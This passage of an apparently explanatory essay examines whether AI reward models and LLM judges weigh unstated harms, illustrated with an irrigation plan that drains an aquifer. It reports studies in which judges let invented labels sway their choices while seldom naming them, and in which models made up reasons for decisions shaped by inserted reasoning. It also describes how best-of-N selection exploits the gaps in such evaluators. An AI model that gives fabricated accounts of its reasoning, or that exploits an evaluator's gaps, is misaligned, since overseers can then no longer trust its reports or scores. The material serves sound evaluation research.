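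A method from earlier work uses the variance in the demonstrations to detect which features the teacher neglected. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then judges whether each feature matters to the task at all. It answers ten times for each feature, and the majority decides. The robot builds its prior from the results:

- It keeps what the demonstrations taught it about features that the teacher handled well.
- For relevant features that the teacher neglected, it treats a wide range of weights as equally plausible.
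- It pulls the weights of irrelevant features towards zero, more strongly when more of GPT-5.2's ten answers agree.

The robot then shows the person two movements and asks which is better. It chooses the pair for which the answer should be most informative. Since it is mainly uncertain about the neglected features, it tends to pick movements that differ in those. It can also tell the person which feature to focus on. If the two movements don't differ in that feature, the answer carries no information about it.

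Across 20 simulated combinations of tasks and neglected features, the new prior earned 13.0 percent more reward than a standard method after five questions and 11.3 percent more after ten. In a test with a kitchen robot that carried a knife, the standard method brought the knife much closer to a cat when the demonstrations had neglected the cat, even after ten questions, whereas the new method kept the knife away.

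Merker and colleagues also tested the questions on 12 people. The new prior and the instruction to focus on a feature each improved the learned reward, and the two together worked best. The researchers had told participants what the robot should care about. The study supports this way of asking questions, but it doesn't test whether the system can find the neglected features itself, because the researchers had given it the correct list.

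Focusing on a feature also has a drawback. In simulations where the teacher had neglected only one feature, results with the focusing instruction improved at first and then declined. The answers taught the robot about the neglected feature but not how to balance it against the others. A water ministry would have the same problem if it asked engineers only which of two plans was better for the aquifer. To learn how much groundwater matters relative to food, it would have to ask about plans that trade one off against the other.

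In this design, the language model decides only whether a variable is relevant, and people supply the weight. This division of labour is sensible, but wrongly judging a variable irrelevant could do lasting harm. The prompt told GPT-5.2 to call a feature irrelevant if its effect was unclear, so an uncertain risk to groundwater could start with a weight near zero, and the system would be unlikely to ask about it. The researchers also gave the robot a short list of candidate features, so it never had to identify a missing one.

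### Why a neural network is different

The farm example assumed that each variable has its own weight. Modern reward models are neural networks, in which many variables share parameters. *BiasReducer* (2026) writes the final step of such a model as

r = w_r·h + b

Here h is a long list of numbers that the network computes from the prompt and the answer, w_r contains one weight for each number, and b is a constant. None of the numbers in h has to represent only groundwater.

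Suppose one of these numbers measures lasting damage to farmland. It rises by 1 for each unit of soil erosion and by 0.5 for each metre that the water table falls in a year. The rain-fed farms differ in erosion, and the model learns a weight of −4 for this number from comparisons between them. A metre of fall then changes the score by 0.5 × −4 = −2, although groundwater never varied in training. Irrigation's lead shrinks from +10 to +6. The groundwater weight now has the right sign but is still too small to change the verdict.

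A falling water table might even wrongly raise the score, if the network represents it together with pumps and other modern equipment and people preferred well-equipped farms. A penalty on large weights no longer removes the accidental weight, because shrinking the shared number's weight would make the model worse at predicting choices about erosion or equipment.

More generally, one small training step on a pair in which people preferred A changes the score of any other text x by approximately

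η × (1 − p) × ∇r(x)·(∇r(A) − ∇r(B))

where ∇r(x) lists how sensitive the score of x is to each parameter. In the simple farm model, the groundwater part of this product is always zero. In a network, a passage about groundwater in x can make its score sensitive to the same parameters as a passage about erosion in A, so training on erosion also changes the score for groundwater.

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which training language models on insecure computer code led to egregious misbehaviour. Those models were producing text rather than evaluating it, but the result shows that narrow training can affect behaviour far beyond the training task.

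*Facts in Stats* (2025) reports a case where further training damaged what a network had already learned. The researchers trained a model on diverse data, then on data with little variety. The model still performed perfectly if only its last layer could change during the second stage, but its performance dropped if the rest of the network could change too. A reward model could likewise lose a useful distinction it learned in pretraining, even if the comparisons used to train it never contradicted that distinction.

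### Does pretraining supply the weight?

A reward model that starts as a language model is trained on text about aquifers before it sees its first comparison. One task that Tien and colleagues studied, in which a robot scratches an itch, suggests why this might help. Their reward models started with random parameters and couldn't learn to recognize successful scratching from contact positions and forces, even with more data. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added a single input that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch. "Unsustainable groundwater use" also combines many simpler facts, and pretraining may supply the concept ready-made.

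The best evidence that reward models inherit preferences as well as concepts comes from Christian and colleagues, who found the contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" described earlier. They had ten leading reward models, some built on Gemma and the others on Llama, score single-word answers to 54 versions of questions such as what the best or worst thing in the world is. They then compared the scores for words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", with the scores for words about communion, or relationships with others, such as "friends".

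When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when it asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, and on average even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers.

The original language models, including versions that had only been pretrained, showed the same contrast in the probabilities they gave these words. Christian and colleagues then compared Llama and Gemma models of many sizes on the question about the greatest thing ever. In all 21 pairings, the Llama model leaned more towards "Freedom" and the Gemma model towards "Love". The gap generally grew with model size, so using larger models may not solve the problem.

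The researchers trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma to see how much preference data it takes to remove such a difference, using the same comparisons and training settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. They also tried four amounts of data from another collection, from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. More data reduced the gap, but the choice of collection made little difference.

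| Reward models compared | Comparisons in training | Difference at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | about 77,000 | narrower, but still there |
| Llama and Gemma | about 106,000 | much reduced |
| Qwen and either of the others | about 106,000 | still there |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by other researchers | more than 630,000 | still large |

The Qwen-based reward model favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap from the others didn't narrow during training on the 77,000 comparisons. The models in the last row were trained with a different method, which is designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities and may have preserved its preferences too.

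This experiment doesn't isolate a variable that never varied in training, because some of the preferred answers presumably had more to do with freedom or friendship than the rejected ones did. Christian and colleagues didn't count how many. Results for single words also may not hold for irrigation plans. But the results show that a reward model's starting point can still affect its scores after training on tens of thousands of comparisons. An inherited weight should last at least as long if the comparisons never vary the variable, since only side effects of other training could change it.

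### Reward models that agree in training and disagree elsewhere

An earlier experiment showed that reward models can disagree even when their base models had the same design and the same source of pretraining text. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determined their initial parameters and which sample of the text they read. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each copy, again changing only the seed, for a total of 25 per task and size.

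The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on new comparisons of the kind they had trained on. At the largest size, their accuracy on comparisons between an assistant's answers averaged 69.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. But when two reward models from different pretrained copies picked the best of 16 new answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Models from the same copy agreed more often. Pretraining had therefore influenced judgements that the comparisons did not settle, and a different random seed was enough to change those judgements.

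Averaging the scores of several reward models can cancel some of these accidents. On a summarizing task, summaries selected by one of the largest reward models beat the originals 85.3 percent of the time on average. That rose to 87.3 percent with the average score of five models from one pretrained copy, and to 90 percent with five from different copies. These win rates come from a larger reward model's scores, so they may overstate how much improvement people would have noticed.

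However, agreement between reward models doesn't show that they are right. In the assistant task, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists, so the comparisons gave no overall reason to favour them. Yet several reward models came to favour lists. After training against the reward models, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, including when the researchers combined five reward models. Similarly, five evaluators of irrigation plans could all give groundwater too little weight.

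Newer reward models also differ on matters that standard tests don't settle. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) evaluated 27 of them and studied five closely. The model with the least bias on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another, and the direction of the bias varied between models. These models may have been trained on different preference data, so the study can't show how much of the variation came from pretraining.

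### Knowing about a variable and using it

Pretraining can teach a model to recognize a variable without teaching it to rely on that variable. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) tested this with RoBERTa, an earlier and much smaller language model. The researchers trained it to sort sentences using examples that fitted two rules equally well, one about grammar and the other about a surface feature of the sentence. They then checked which rule the model applied when the two gave different answers.

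If the model chose the surface rule, the researchers repeated the training with some examples that fitted only the grammatical rule. The fewer of these a model needed before it switched, the stronger its existing preference for grammar. Pretraining could produce this preference, but only with a great deal of text. Learning to recognize grammatical features was necessary for the preference but didn't guarantee it.

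A feature's weight also depends on how easily the model can extract it from its own representations. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites earlier work by Lovering and colleagues, who could predict a feature's influence from how extractable it was after pretraining and how much evidence for it the later training contained. In the valley, crop yields and costs are probably easier to extract than aquifer damage that shows only after decades. If so, an evaluator might rely on yields and costs even where groundwater explained people's choices equally well.

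A model's ability to answer questions about a subject may be a poor guide to what it will learn from new examples. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) tested 11 models on factual relations, checking before fine-tuning whether a linear formula could compute the answers from each model's internal numbers. Where it could, the models were better at extending what they learned to new cases. How well a model could recall the answers when asked also predicted success, but mostly because the formula tended to work for those answers too.

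The formula also helped explain the models' mistakes. Its top three answers accounted for 21.5 percent of the errors after training, compared with 8.8 percent when the researchers shuffled the errors. The original model's own top three answers accounted for 11.5 percent, compared with 7.3 percent after shuffling. The relations were factual, so the result may not carry over to values. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model that explains aquifer depletion well will give it a suitable weight after further training.

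Another approach is to ask a language model directly for its prior. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a method of asking about a feature's effect and reading the answer from the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. Adding background information before the question could shift those probabilities, so the researchers recommend short prompts. A developer could get a first estimate of the groundwater weight this way, but the estimate would depend partly on the wording of the question.

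### What varied, and where

How much to trust a variable's weight depends on whether the variable differed between the options in the training comparisons, varied only in the pretraining text, or varied in neither.

Harvest size varied in the comparisons between rain-fed farms. People's choices are therefore direct evidence of its weight, unless it always changed together with something else. Developers can test the weight on new comparisons and collect more of them if the weight is wrong.

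Groundwater varied only in the pretraining text, which describes valleys where wells failed and others where they didn't. Many of the writers said which was worse. A reward model built on a pretrained language model can inherit a weight for such a variable from pretraining or acquire one through shared parameters. For these models, the crude form of the worry, that a variable gets no weight if the comparisons never varied it, is therefore probably often false, though it does hold in the simple model with a penalty.

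The evidence supports a more careful form of the worry, which is that nobody can rely on this weight. Christian and colleagues found that inherited preferences depend on the choice of base model, and Eisenstein and colleagues found differences between models that varied only in their random seeds. A ministry that replaced a Llama-based evaluator with a Gemma-based one could change how much groundwater counts without changing any comparisons. Both evaluators might still do equally well on every test that involved only rain-fed farms.

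The ministry could correct the weight by adding comparisons in which groundwater varies independently of the harvest. With a prompted judge, it could also add a rule to the prompt, such as that a plan which exhausts its aquifer must fail, but it would still have to check that the rule changes the judge's scores. Some researchers try to shape what a model inherits before it sees any comparisons. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* mentions 2026 work that first trains models on documents describing the desired principles, so that later training generalizes better.

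Some variables appear in neither the comparisons nor the pretraining text. Suppose someone had trained a language model on everything published by 1970 and asked it to compare refrigerants. The training text would have described chlorofluorocarbons as stable, non-flammable and far less toxic than older refrigerants. It would not have mentioned that they destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, because chemists first proposed that in 1974. Nothing in training would have taught the model to lower their score for it, and asking the model in different ways would not have uncovered the danger.

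But whether a variable is new can depend on how someone describes it. By 1970, doctors had written a lot about ultraviolet light and skin cancer. If a report had stated that one refrigerant would let more ultraviolet light reach the ground, the model could have used that knowledge to give the harm some weight. Someone else would have had to discover the connection between the refrigerant and the light.

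## When a judge discusses a variable, does the variable change its score?

To find out whether an evaluator considered groundwater, people usually check whether its reasoning mentions groundwater. This can mislead them, because groundwater can change a plan's score without appearing in the reasoning (weight without mention), or appear in the reasoning while barely changing the score (mention without weight).

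The reply to the worry is that a model can raise groundwater unprompted and mark the plan down for it. A model that discusses groundwater without lowering its score is a more serious problem for this reply than one that lowers its score without mentioning groundwater. The second model is hard to check, but its scores can still be right. Most experiments nevertheless look for unmentioned influences on the score, because these are easier to demonstrate. Researchers add a detail that should make no difference, see whether the verdict changes, and search the explanation for the detail. To show that a model mentioned a detail but didn't weigh it, they also need to know how much the score should have changed.

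### Labels that judges follow but rarely name

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave six judges pairs of texts with invented labels. For example, the researchers labelled one text as dating from 2025 and the other as dating from 1950, then swapped the labels without changing the texts. Other labels gave the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education, or identified the author as a person or a language model. The judges compared 100 pairs from ELI5, a collection of plain-language answers to factual questions, and 100 pairs from LitBench, a collection of creative writing. Each judge picked the better text and gave a brief reason.

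The researchers measured how much the swap changed a judge's choices. If a judge picks the first text in 60 of 100 pairs when that text has the "2025" label, and in 30 when it has the "1950" label, the shift is 30 points. Across all judges and labels, the average shift was about 18 points on ELI5 and 23 on LitBench. The judges' reasons named the label 10 percent of the time on ELI5 and 2 percent on LitBench. Individual results varied widely:

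| Judge | Label | Texts | Shift in choices (points) | Reasons that name the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | date | ELI5 | 30 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | date | ELI5 | 37 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | date | ELI5 | 32 | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | date | LitBench | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | education | LitBench | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ethnicity | ELI5 | 0 | 25% |
| Qwen3 235B | ethnicity | ELI5 | −3 | 46% |

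An honest judge needs to name the label only when the label decides its choice. Suppose swapping the labels changes the choice in 30 of 100 pairs. The judge sees each pair twice and gives 200 reasons, but the labels may have decided as few as 30 of those 200 choices. An honest judge could then name the label in only 15 percent of its reasons, half the size of the shift. By that standard, a 10 percent mention rate is not low for the 18-point average shift on ELI5. But most of those mentions came from Gemma 3 and Qwen3, whereas GPT-4o never mentioned the dates that shifted its choices by 30 points. On LitBench, the mention rate was 2 percent, which is low even by this standard.

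The prompt also listed the choice before the reason, so the judges presumably wrote them in that order. A language model writes its text in sequence, so a reason written after the choice can't have influenced the choice. The experiment therefore shows that explanations after the fact are unreliable, but it shows much less about judges that reason before they score.

The ethnicity labels produced the opposite pattern. Nearly half of Qwen3's reasons on ELI5 mentioned them, but its choices hardly shifted. That is desirable here, since an author's ethnicity shouldn't affect the verdict, but it shows that a judge can discuss a variable without giving it much weight. However, the shift is a net figure, so it would be zero even if the labels had moved five choices one way and five the other.

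### Explanations that change when the verdict doesn't

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked more closely at how labels affect explanations. In most of their experiments, five small open models compared two summaries of the same document. A single language model had written both as paraphrases of each other, so there was little reason to prefer either. The researchers varied only the labels:

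- The judge saw no labels.
- One label attributed a summary to a language model, and the other attributed its rival to an older summarizing program.
- The same labels appeared the other way round.
- The summaries had badges that sounded credible but carried no information.
- The judge gave a verdict with the reversed labels, and then the researchers corrected them.

Misleading labels changed the judges' explanations even when the verdict stayed the same. In these cases, about 43 percent of Mistral-7B's explanations used language that matched the label, as did 25 to 35 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's. For the other three judges, the figure was at most about 10 percent. Tapwal and colleagues also report that the explanations drifted by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under their formula, explanations that far apart would be nearly opposite in meaning, which is hard to believe when both argue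 for the same verdict. The result is therefore more trustworthy as evidence that the explanations changed than as a measure of how much they changed.

If an explanation can change without the verdict changing, it can't be a full account of what produced the verdict. For example, a minor change in the prompt could remove a paragraph on groundwater from a review of the valley plan without changing the score.

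### Flaws that judges name but hardly count

The clearest evidence that a judge can discuss a variable without adjusting its score enough comes from *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), which proposes publishing research as structured files that AI agents can read and check. Its automated auditor flagged a planted flaw as critical in 22 of 23 test cases, but the score did not fall as far as the scoring rules prescribed. Without a prescribed deduction, a small one might only mean that the auditor and the researchers disagreed about how serious the flaw was.

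Marking schemes play the same role in school exams. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had four models mark 224 answers from high-school mathematics exams. Each model first compared the student's steps with the marking scheme, then gave a score. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, was wrong by two points or more on 26 percent of the answers, and GPT-5.2 was wrong by that much on 41 percent. When a second person re-marked 50 of the answers, no score differed from the original by two points or more, so the marking scheme did not cause the models' errors.

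Mao and colleagues then examined the 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was wrong by at least two points. In 26 of them, the judge and the human marker disagreed about how serious an error was, often because the judge gave partial credit that the marker had refused. In another 20, the judge was too lenient about gaps in the student's logic. In two case studies, the judge named the key error and still gave too many points. It may have missed some of the other errors entirely, so we can't tell from the 26 cases how often it named an error and then underweighted it. But they suggest that misjudging severity is a common failure, even for a judge that analyses every step before scoring.

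In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which tests judges in several languages, human annotators said that a judge's reasoning contradicted its stated conclusion in only 1.8 percent of cases. However, a judge can underweight groundwater without contradicting itself. It might write that the plan neglects the long-term water supply but is otherwise excellent, and give it 8 out of 10 when it may deserve a 2.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used an automated audit to check whether judges' critiques were consistent with their verdicts. Two judges, with 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met specific criteria. A larger model then read each critique and decided whether it supported the verdict. If the judge had said an answer met a criterion, the critique had to support every part of that criterion. If the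 judge had said it didn't, the critique had to identify at least one failure.

In seven of eight comparisons, the critique supported the verdict more often when the judge wrote the verdict first. We would expect this if the judge were writing the critique to justify a decision it had already made. A high consistency score is therefore poor evidence that the critique influenced the verdict, and could even be a sign of rationalization.

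True-or-false verdicts were also more consistent with their critiques than ratings from 0 to 10, again in seven of eight comparisons. A rating lets the judge acknowledge a failure and then deduct too little for it. With a true-or-false verdict, the deduction depends only on the criterion's preset weight. The audit accepted small differences in how a judge converted partial success into a rating, so it would catch a judge that described a total failure and gave 9 out of 10, but might miss one that deducted slightly too little every time.

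### How much do morally relevant facts change a judgment?

Researchers can also ignore the explanations and measure a variable's weight directly, by changing a relevant fact and recording how the judgment changes. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, did this with 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. They added context to make up to three new versions of each dilemma, depending on which suited it. One spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. They asked 22 models about each version 60 times, varying the wording and the order of the options.

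Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, most of them by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the shift was 12.2 points when the person affected was someone close, 10.5 when the description was vivid and 8.3 when it spelled out the benefits. Most models instead responded most strongly to the benefits.

A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas was a poor guide to whether added context would shift its judgments as it shifted theirs. GPT-4o mini agreed with the survey on 65 percent of the original dilemmas, and OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed on only 35 percent. Yet OpenHermes's shifts correlated more strongly with people's, both for benefits (0.52, compared with 0.40) and for suffering (0.61, compared with 0.50). These correlations are imprecise because they come from only 20 dilemmas, but they are a reason not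 to infer how much weight an evaluator gives a variable from its verdict on a single version of a plan. An evaluator that correctly approves a plan when the aquifer is stable might also approve it when the aquifer is failing.

The version that spelled out the benefits is the most relevant to unstated variables. Sauter and Schirmer kept the outcomes of each dilemma the same, so this version mostly made explicit what a careful reader could already have inferred, yet the models' judgments still shifted. If plan evaluators behave the same way, they will give less weight to a danger they have to infer than to the same danger stated plainly. People showed the effect too, so it may not be specific to language models.

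The researchers turned the models' reasoning off for the main experiment, and turning it on made only a marginal difference to how much the models responded to context. The experiment measured only the models' choices, so it can't show whether a model that discussed a victim's suffering gave that suffering more weight.

### When written reasoning does drive the verdict

Experiments that change a model's written reasoning show that the reasoning can have a large effect on the output. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open reasoning models for 50 lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item that the models almost always included, such as Albert Einstein in the list of scientists. They then started the model's reasoning with a sentence containing an instruction to leave that item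 out and a reason for doing so. The model continued from there as if the sentence were its own.

The expected item appeared in over 99 percent of the lists before the insertion and in 7 to 44 percent after it, depending on the model and the reason. So the written reasoning influenced the model's decision rather than just describing one it had already made.

The researchers then asked the models why they had left the item out. When the inserted reason was a hatred of humans, the three models acknowledged it 1, 5 and 18 percent of the time. When the reason was more plausible, such as pseudoscientific groups misusing Einstein's name, the rates were 14, 35 and 71 percent. Otherwise the models usually made up another explanation, such as wanting a diverse range of fields. Hao and colleagues counted an answer as an acknowledgement only if it repeated the inserted reason and accepted it as the model's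 own, so these rates are lower bounds. Even so, a ministry that wants to know why a plan failed would do better to read what the evaluator wrote before scoring than to ask it afterwards.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems that judges give weight to the variables they mention. The inserted sentence gave both the decision and the reason for it, so the model only had to follow an instruction. A judge that writes "the aquifer may run dry" still has to decide how many points to deduct. A closer test would insert that sentence without a recommendation and measure the change in score.

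Reasoning before the verdict seems to affect weaker judges most, though not always for the better. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing the explanation that preceded the verdict made most judges less consistent, especially the weaker ones. Some of the strongest models were unaffected or improved on hard cases. Zhang, Li and colleagues used their judges to train other models, and putting the verdict first gave the best average results in 12 of 16 comparisons, with the greatest advantage for the smaller judge. They suggest that a weak judge sometimes writes an inaccurate critique and then follows it to the wrong verdict.

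The two results are compatible, because a judge can follow its own reasoning consistently and still be wrong. In both cases, what the judge writes first seems to influence the verdict. For the irrigation plan, a mistaken paragraph on groundwater could therefore do more harm than no paragraph.

Tapwal and colleagues found a way of tying the verdict more closely to the reasoning. They compared three procedures:

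1. The judge gives a verdict with a brief explanation.
2. The judge considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, then decides.
3. The judge writes notes on the same four criteria and quotes the passages that support them. It can't change the notes afterwards, and it has to score the summaries from the notes alone.

After judging with reversed labels, the judges saw the correct ones and could revise their verdicts. Judges that gave a direct verdict changed it 76 to 85 percent of the time, and those that considered the four criteria first did so about as often (76 to 82 percent). Judges with fixed notes changed their verdict only 5 to 22 percent of the time. They also declared many more ties than judges that gave a direct verdict, but this probably doesn't explain why they revised less. Judges that considered the criteria without fixed notes also declared ties often, at least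 when they saw no labels, and still revised most of their verdicts.

Asking for structured reasoning without fixing the notes could even make a judge easier to mislead. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, its chance of winning rose by 4 to 11 percentage points if the judge gave a direct verdict and by 9 to 14 points if it considered the criteria first. With fixed notes, the chance rose by at most 2 points. These results come from small models and a single task, and the researchers report no margins of error, so the large differences deserve more confidence than the small ones.

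Fixed notes would help only partly with the valley plan. If an annex reports a falling water table, the evaluator can quote it and must then consider the quotation when scoring. If the plan omits groundwater, the evaluator has nothing to quote, so the procedure would have to allow notes about what is missing. Fixing the notes also doesn't determine how to weight the criteria. Tapwal and colleagues weighted the four criteria equally by default, which would give a ruined aquifer too little weight.

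### A test that separates the steps

The experiments with labels recorded both choices and mentions, but the labels should not have affected the choices. Sauter and Schirmer varied facts that should matter, but they didn't count mentions. A test of plan evaluators could combine the two approaches by varying a relevant fact across several versions of the same plan, then recording each version's score and whether the evaluator mentions the fact.

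Take the standard from the rain-fed farm example, in which irrigation gains 10 points over rain-fed farming for its extra harvest and loses 8 for each metre that the water table falls per year. The researchers would prepare three kinds of version:

- **Stated:** an annex says that the water table will fall by 0, 1 or 2 metres a year. The correct scores are 10, 2 and −6.
- **Inferable:** the annex is gone, but the plan describes a dry valley, thirsty crops and new pumps. Suppose that the water table falls by 1.5 metres a year on average under plans with these clues. The correct score is 10 − 8 × 1.5 = −2.
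- **Neither:** the plan has no annex and no clues. Suppose that the average fall under such plans is 0.25 metres. The correct score is 10 − 8 × 0.25 = 8.

The researchers would have to replace the clues with details that are equally expensive and equally good for the harvest, or the score could change for reasons unrelated to groundwater. All the numbers in this table are invented to show what different evaluators would look like:

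| Evaluator | Stated, 0 m | Stated, 1 m | Stated, 2 m | Inferable | Neither | Mentions groundwater when inferable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 10 | 2 | −6 | −2 | 8 | |
| Notices and weighs | 10 | 3 | −4 | −0.5 | 8.25 | 90% |
| Weighs without mentioning | 10 | 2 | −6 | −2 | 8 | 5% |
| Fails to notice | 10 | 2 | −6 | 8 | 8 | 5% |
| Discusses but hardly counts | 10 | 9 | 8 | 8.5 | 9.75 | 90% |
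| Gives a standard warning | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

The stated versions show how much weight each evaluator gives to groundwater. The evaluator that discusses groundwater but hardly counts it lowers its score by only 1 point per metre of fall, when it should lower it by 8. Dividing its score drop in the inferable version by this weight gives the fall it seems to have assumed, (10 − 8.5) / 1 = 1.5 metres, so it estimated the danger correctly but gave it too little weight. The evaluator that fails to notice has the right weight, but the same calculation gives (10 − 8) / 8 = 0.25 metres, which is the average for plans with no clues at all, so it isn't using the clues.

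This calculation assumes that an evaluator gives an inferred metre of fall the same weight as one stated in the plan. If it discounts inferred dangers, as the results on moral dilemmas suggest it might, the test will understate its estimate. The researchers could check by asking it to estimate the fall in a separate session, so that it isn't reminded of groundwater while scoring.

The reply is right about an evaluator whose scores fall steeply with the stated level and are also low when the danger has to be inferred. This is true even if the evaluator never mentions groundwater, though its scores would then be hard for people to check. The worry is right about an evaluator that gives the same score whether the danger can be inferred or there are no clues to it. Requiring every plan to include a forecast would fix that evaluator, but not the one that discusses groundwater and gives it little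 weight in its score.

The evaluator with the standard warning shows why all three kinds of version are necessary. It brings up groundwater in every review and always deducts 6 points, so it gives the inferable version the same score as a plan with a stable aquifer. Researchers who tested it only on the inferable version would see a relevant paragraph and a lower score, and might mistakenly conclude that it had understood the danger.

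The researchers could also test whether the evaluator's sentences about groundwater cause the low score. They would delete those sentences from its reasoning and let it continue to a score. If the score for the inferable version rises from −0.5 to about 8, the sentences caused the low score. If the score stays the same, groundwater affects it in some way that doesn't depend on those sentences.

The results would depend considerably on what counts as a mention. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, two models reviewed answers that relied on replaced clauses, with both the old and new versions in view. They caught 62 and 76 percent of the faults when any objection counted, but 33 and 24 percent when they had to say that the clause was no longer in force, which reversed their order. In the valley, a remark that the plan "should consider water" shouldn't count as much as a warning that the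 wells will lower the aquifer. The stricter rule is harder to apply, however, and the program that scored the reviewers agreed with a human annotator on only 35 of 50 replies.

Scores also vary by chance. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), at least one in five of a judge's ratings differed from the rating it gave most often to the same answer. Suppose an evaluator's scores for one version have a standard deviation of 3 points. Averaging 36 scores gives a standard error of 0.5, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.7. A difference of 2 points would then be hard to explain by chance, but a difference of 1 point would not. The researchers would also need many different plans, because repeating one plan only shows how the evaluator responds to that plan's wording.

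Some judges use only a small part of the scale, which can make it look as if they mention a variable without giving it weight. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found that preferred answers often scored above 8 out of 10 and rejected ones only slightly lower. A one-point deduction for groundwater might therefore be a severe penalty for such a judge. The researchers could check by also removing 4,000 tonnes from the harvest, which should lower the score by 8 points, the same as losing one metre of groundwater. If the judge deducts 1 point for each change, it compresses its scores but still weighs food against water correctly. If it deducts 8 points for the harvest and 1 for the groundwater, it gives groundwater too little weight.

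## Is it enough to notice most omissions once plans are selected for high scores?

Suppose an evaluator catches nine out of ten serious omissions on such a test. That may be good enough if a water ministry uses the evaluator to review a single plan. But planners can have a language model write 1,000 drafts and submit the one that scores highest.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 drafts omit a serious harm, such as an aquifer that will run dry, and each has larger stated benefits than any good draft. This is plausible because a plan that uses up the groundwater can offer a bigger harvest. The evaluator catches each harmful draft independently with a probability of 90 percent and never rejects a good one. On average, it lets five harmful drafts through and judges the other 995 drafts correctly. But the chance that it catches all 50 is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. If it misses even one, a harmful draft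 is selected.

The table gives the chance that the winner is harmful when 5 percent of the drafts are:

| Drafts | Harmful drafts | Evaluator catches 90% | Catches 99% | Catches 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 5 | 41% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 99.5% | 39% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 500 | almost 100% | 99% | 39% |

To keep the risk about the same when the planners write ten times as many drafts, the evaluator has to cut the share of harmful drafts it misses to a tenth of what it was.

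These figures depend on the harmful drafts looking better than the good ones. If the ministry chose at random among the 955 or so drafts that pass, the chance of choosing a harmful one would be only about 0.5 percent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves more generally that when a system picks at random among the candidates a judge accepts, its success rate approaches the share of them that are good. If the system instead picks the highest score, its success rate depends only on the share of good candidates among the top-scoring ones.

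### Good scores on average, poor choices

Standard tests of judges can miss this problem. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 user prompts and compared its scores with reference scores. The correlation was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest gave 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

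Most of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, since some prompts got better answers from every model. Similarly, an evaluator could correctly score plans for wet valleys above plans for dry ones and still be poor at choosing between two plans for the same valley.

GPT-5 also gave two answers the same score about two-thirds of the time. In a separate test on pairs, Landesberg asked it to compare the answers directly, and it achieved 61 percent of the possible improvement, up from 21 percent with separate scores. Some pairs contained a deliberately bad answer, which made the task easier, and direct comparison helped less reliably when there were four answers to choose from. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) likewise found that judges of research agents were less accurate at picking the one sound result from a group than at comparing it with one flawed alternative.

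A plan that passes is also more likely to be harmful when good plans are rare. Suppose a judge passes every good plan and 10 percent of harmful ones. About 9 percent of the plans that pass are harmful if half of all plans are good, but about 91 percent are if only one in 100 is good. So if a planner's first 40 drafts fail and the next one passes, the ministry should be more suspicious of it than of a first draft that passes, because the failures suggest that the planner rarely produces good plans. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this pattern in mathematics, where human experts rechecked answers that had passed a verifier and found that more of them were wrong when the model had needed more attempts. Language-model judges underestimated the number of wrong answers.

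A better planner can also make the judge less reliable. Iyengar compared 17 models on programming problems that had both a basic and a more thorough set of tests. Among programs that failed the thorough tests, 1.5 percent of those by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, passed the basic tests, compared with 31 percent of those by GPT-4o. Most of the reward models he examined also accepted more wrong answers from a larger model than from a smaller one, until he set a separate pass mark for each. A ministry that measured its evaluator's catch rate on last year's drafts would therefore need to measure it again after upgrading the planner.

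### When does reading the plan again help?

An obvious remedy is to have the evaluator read every draft several times. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula that helps to explain when this works:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

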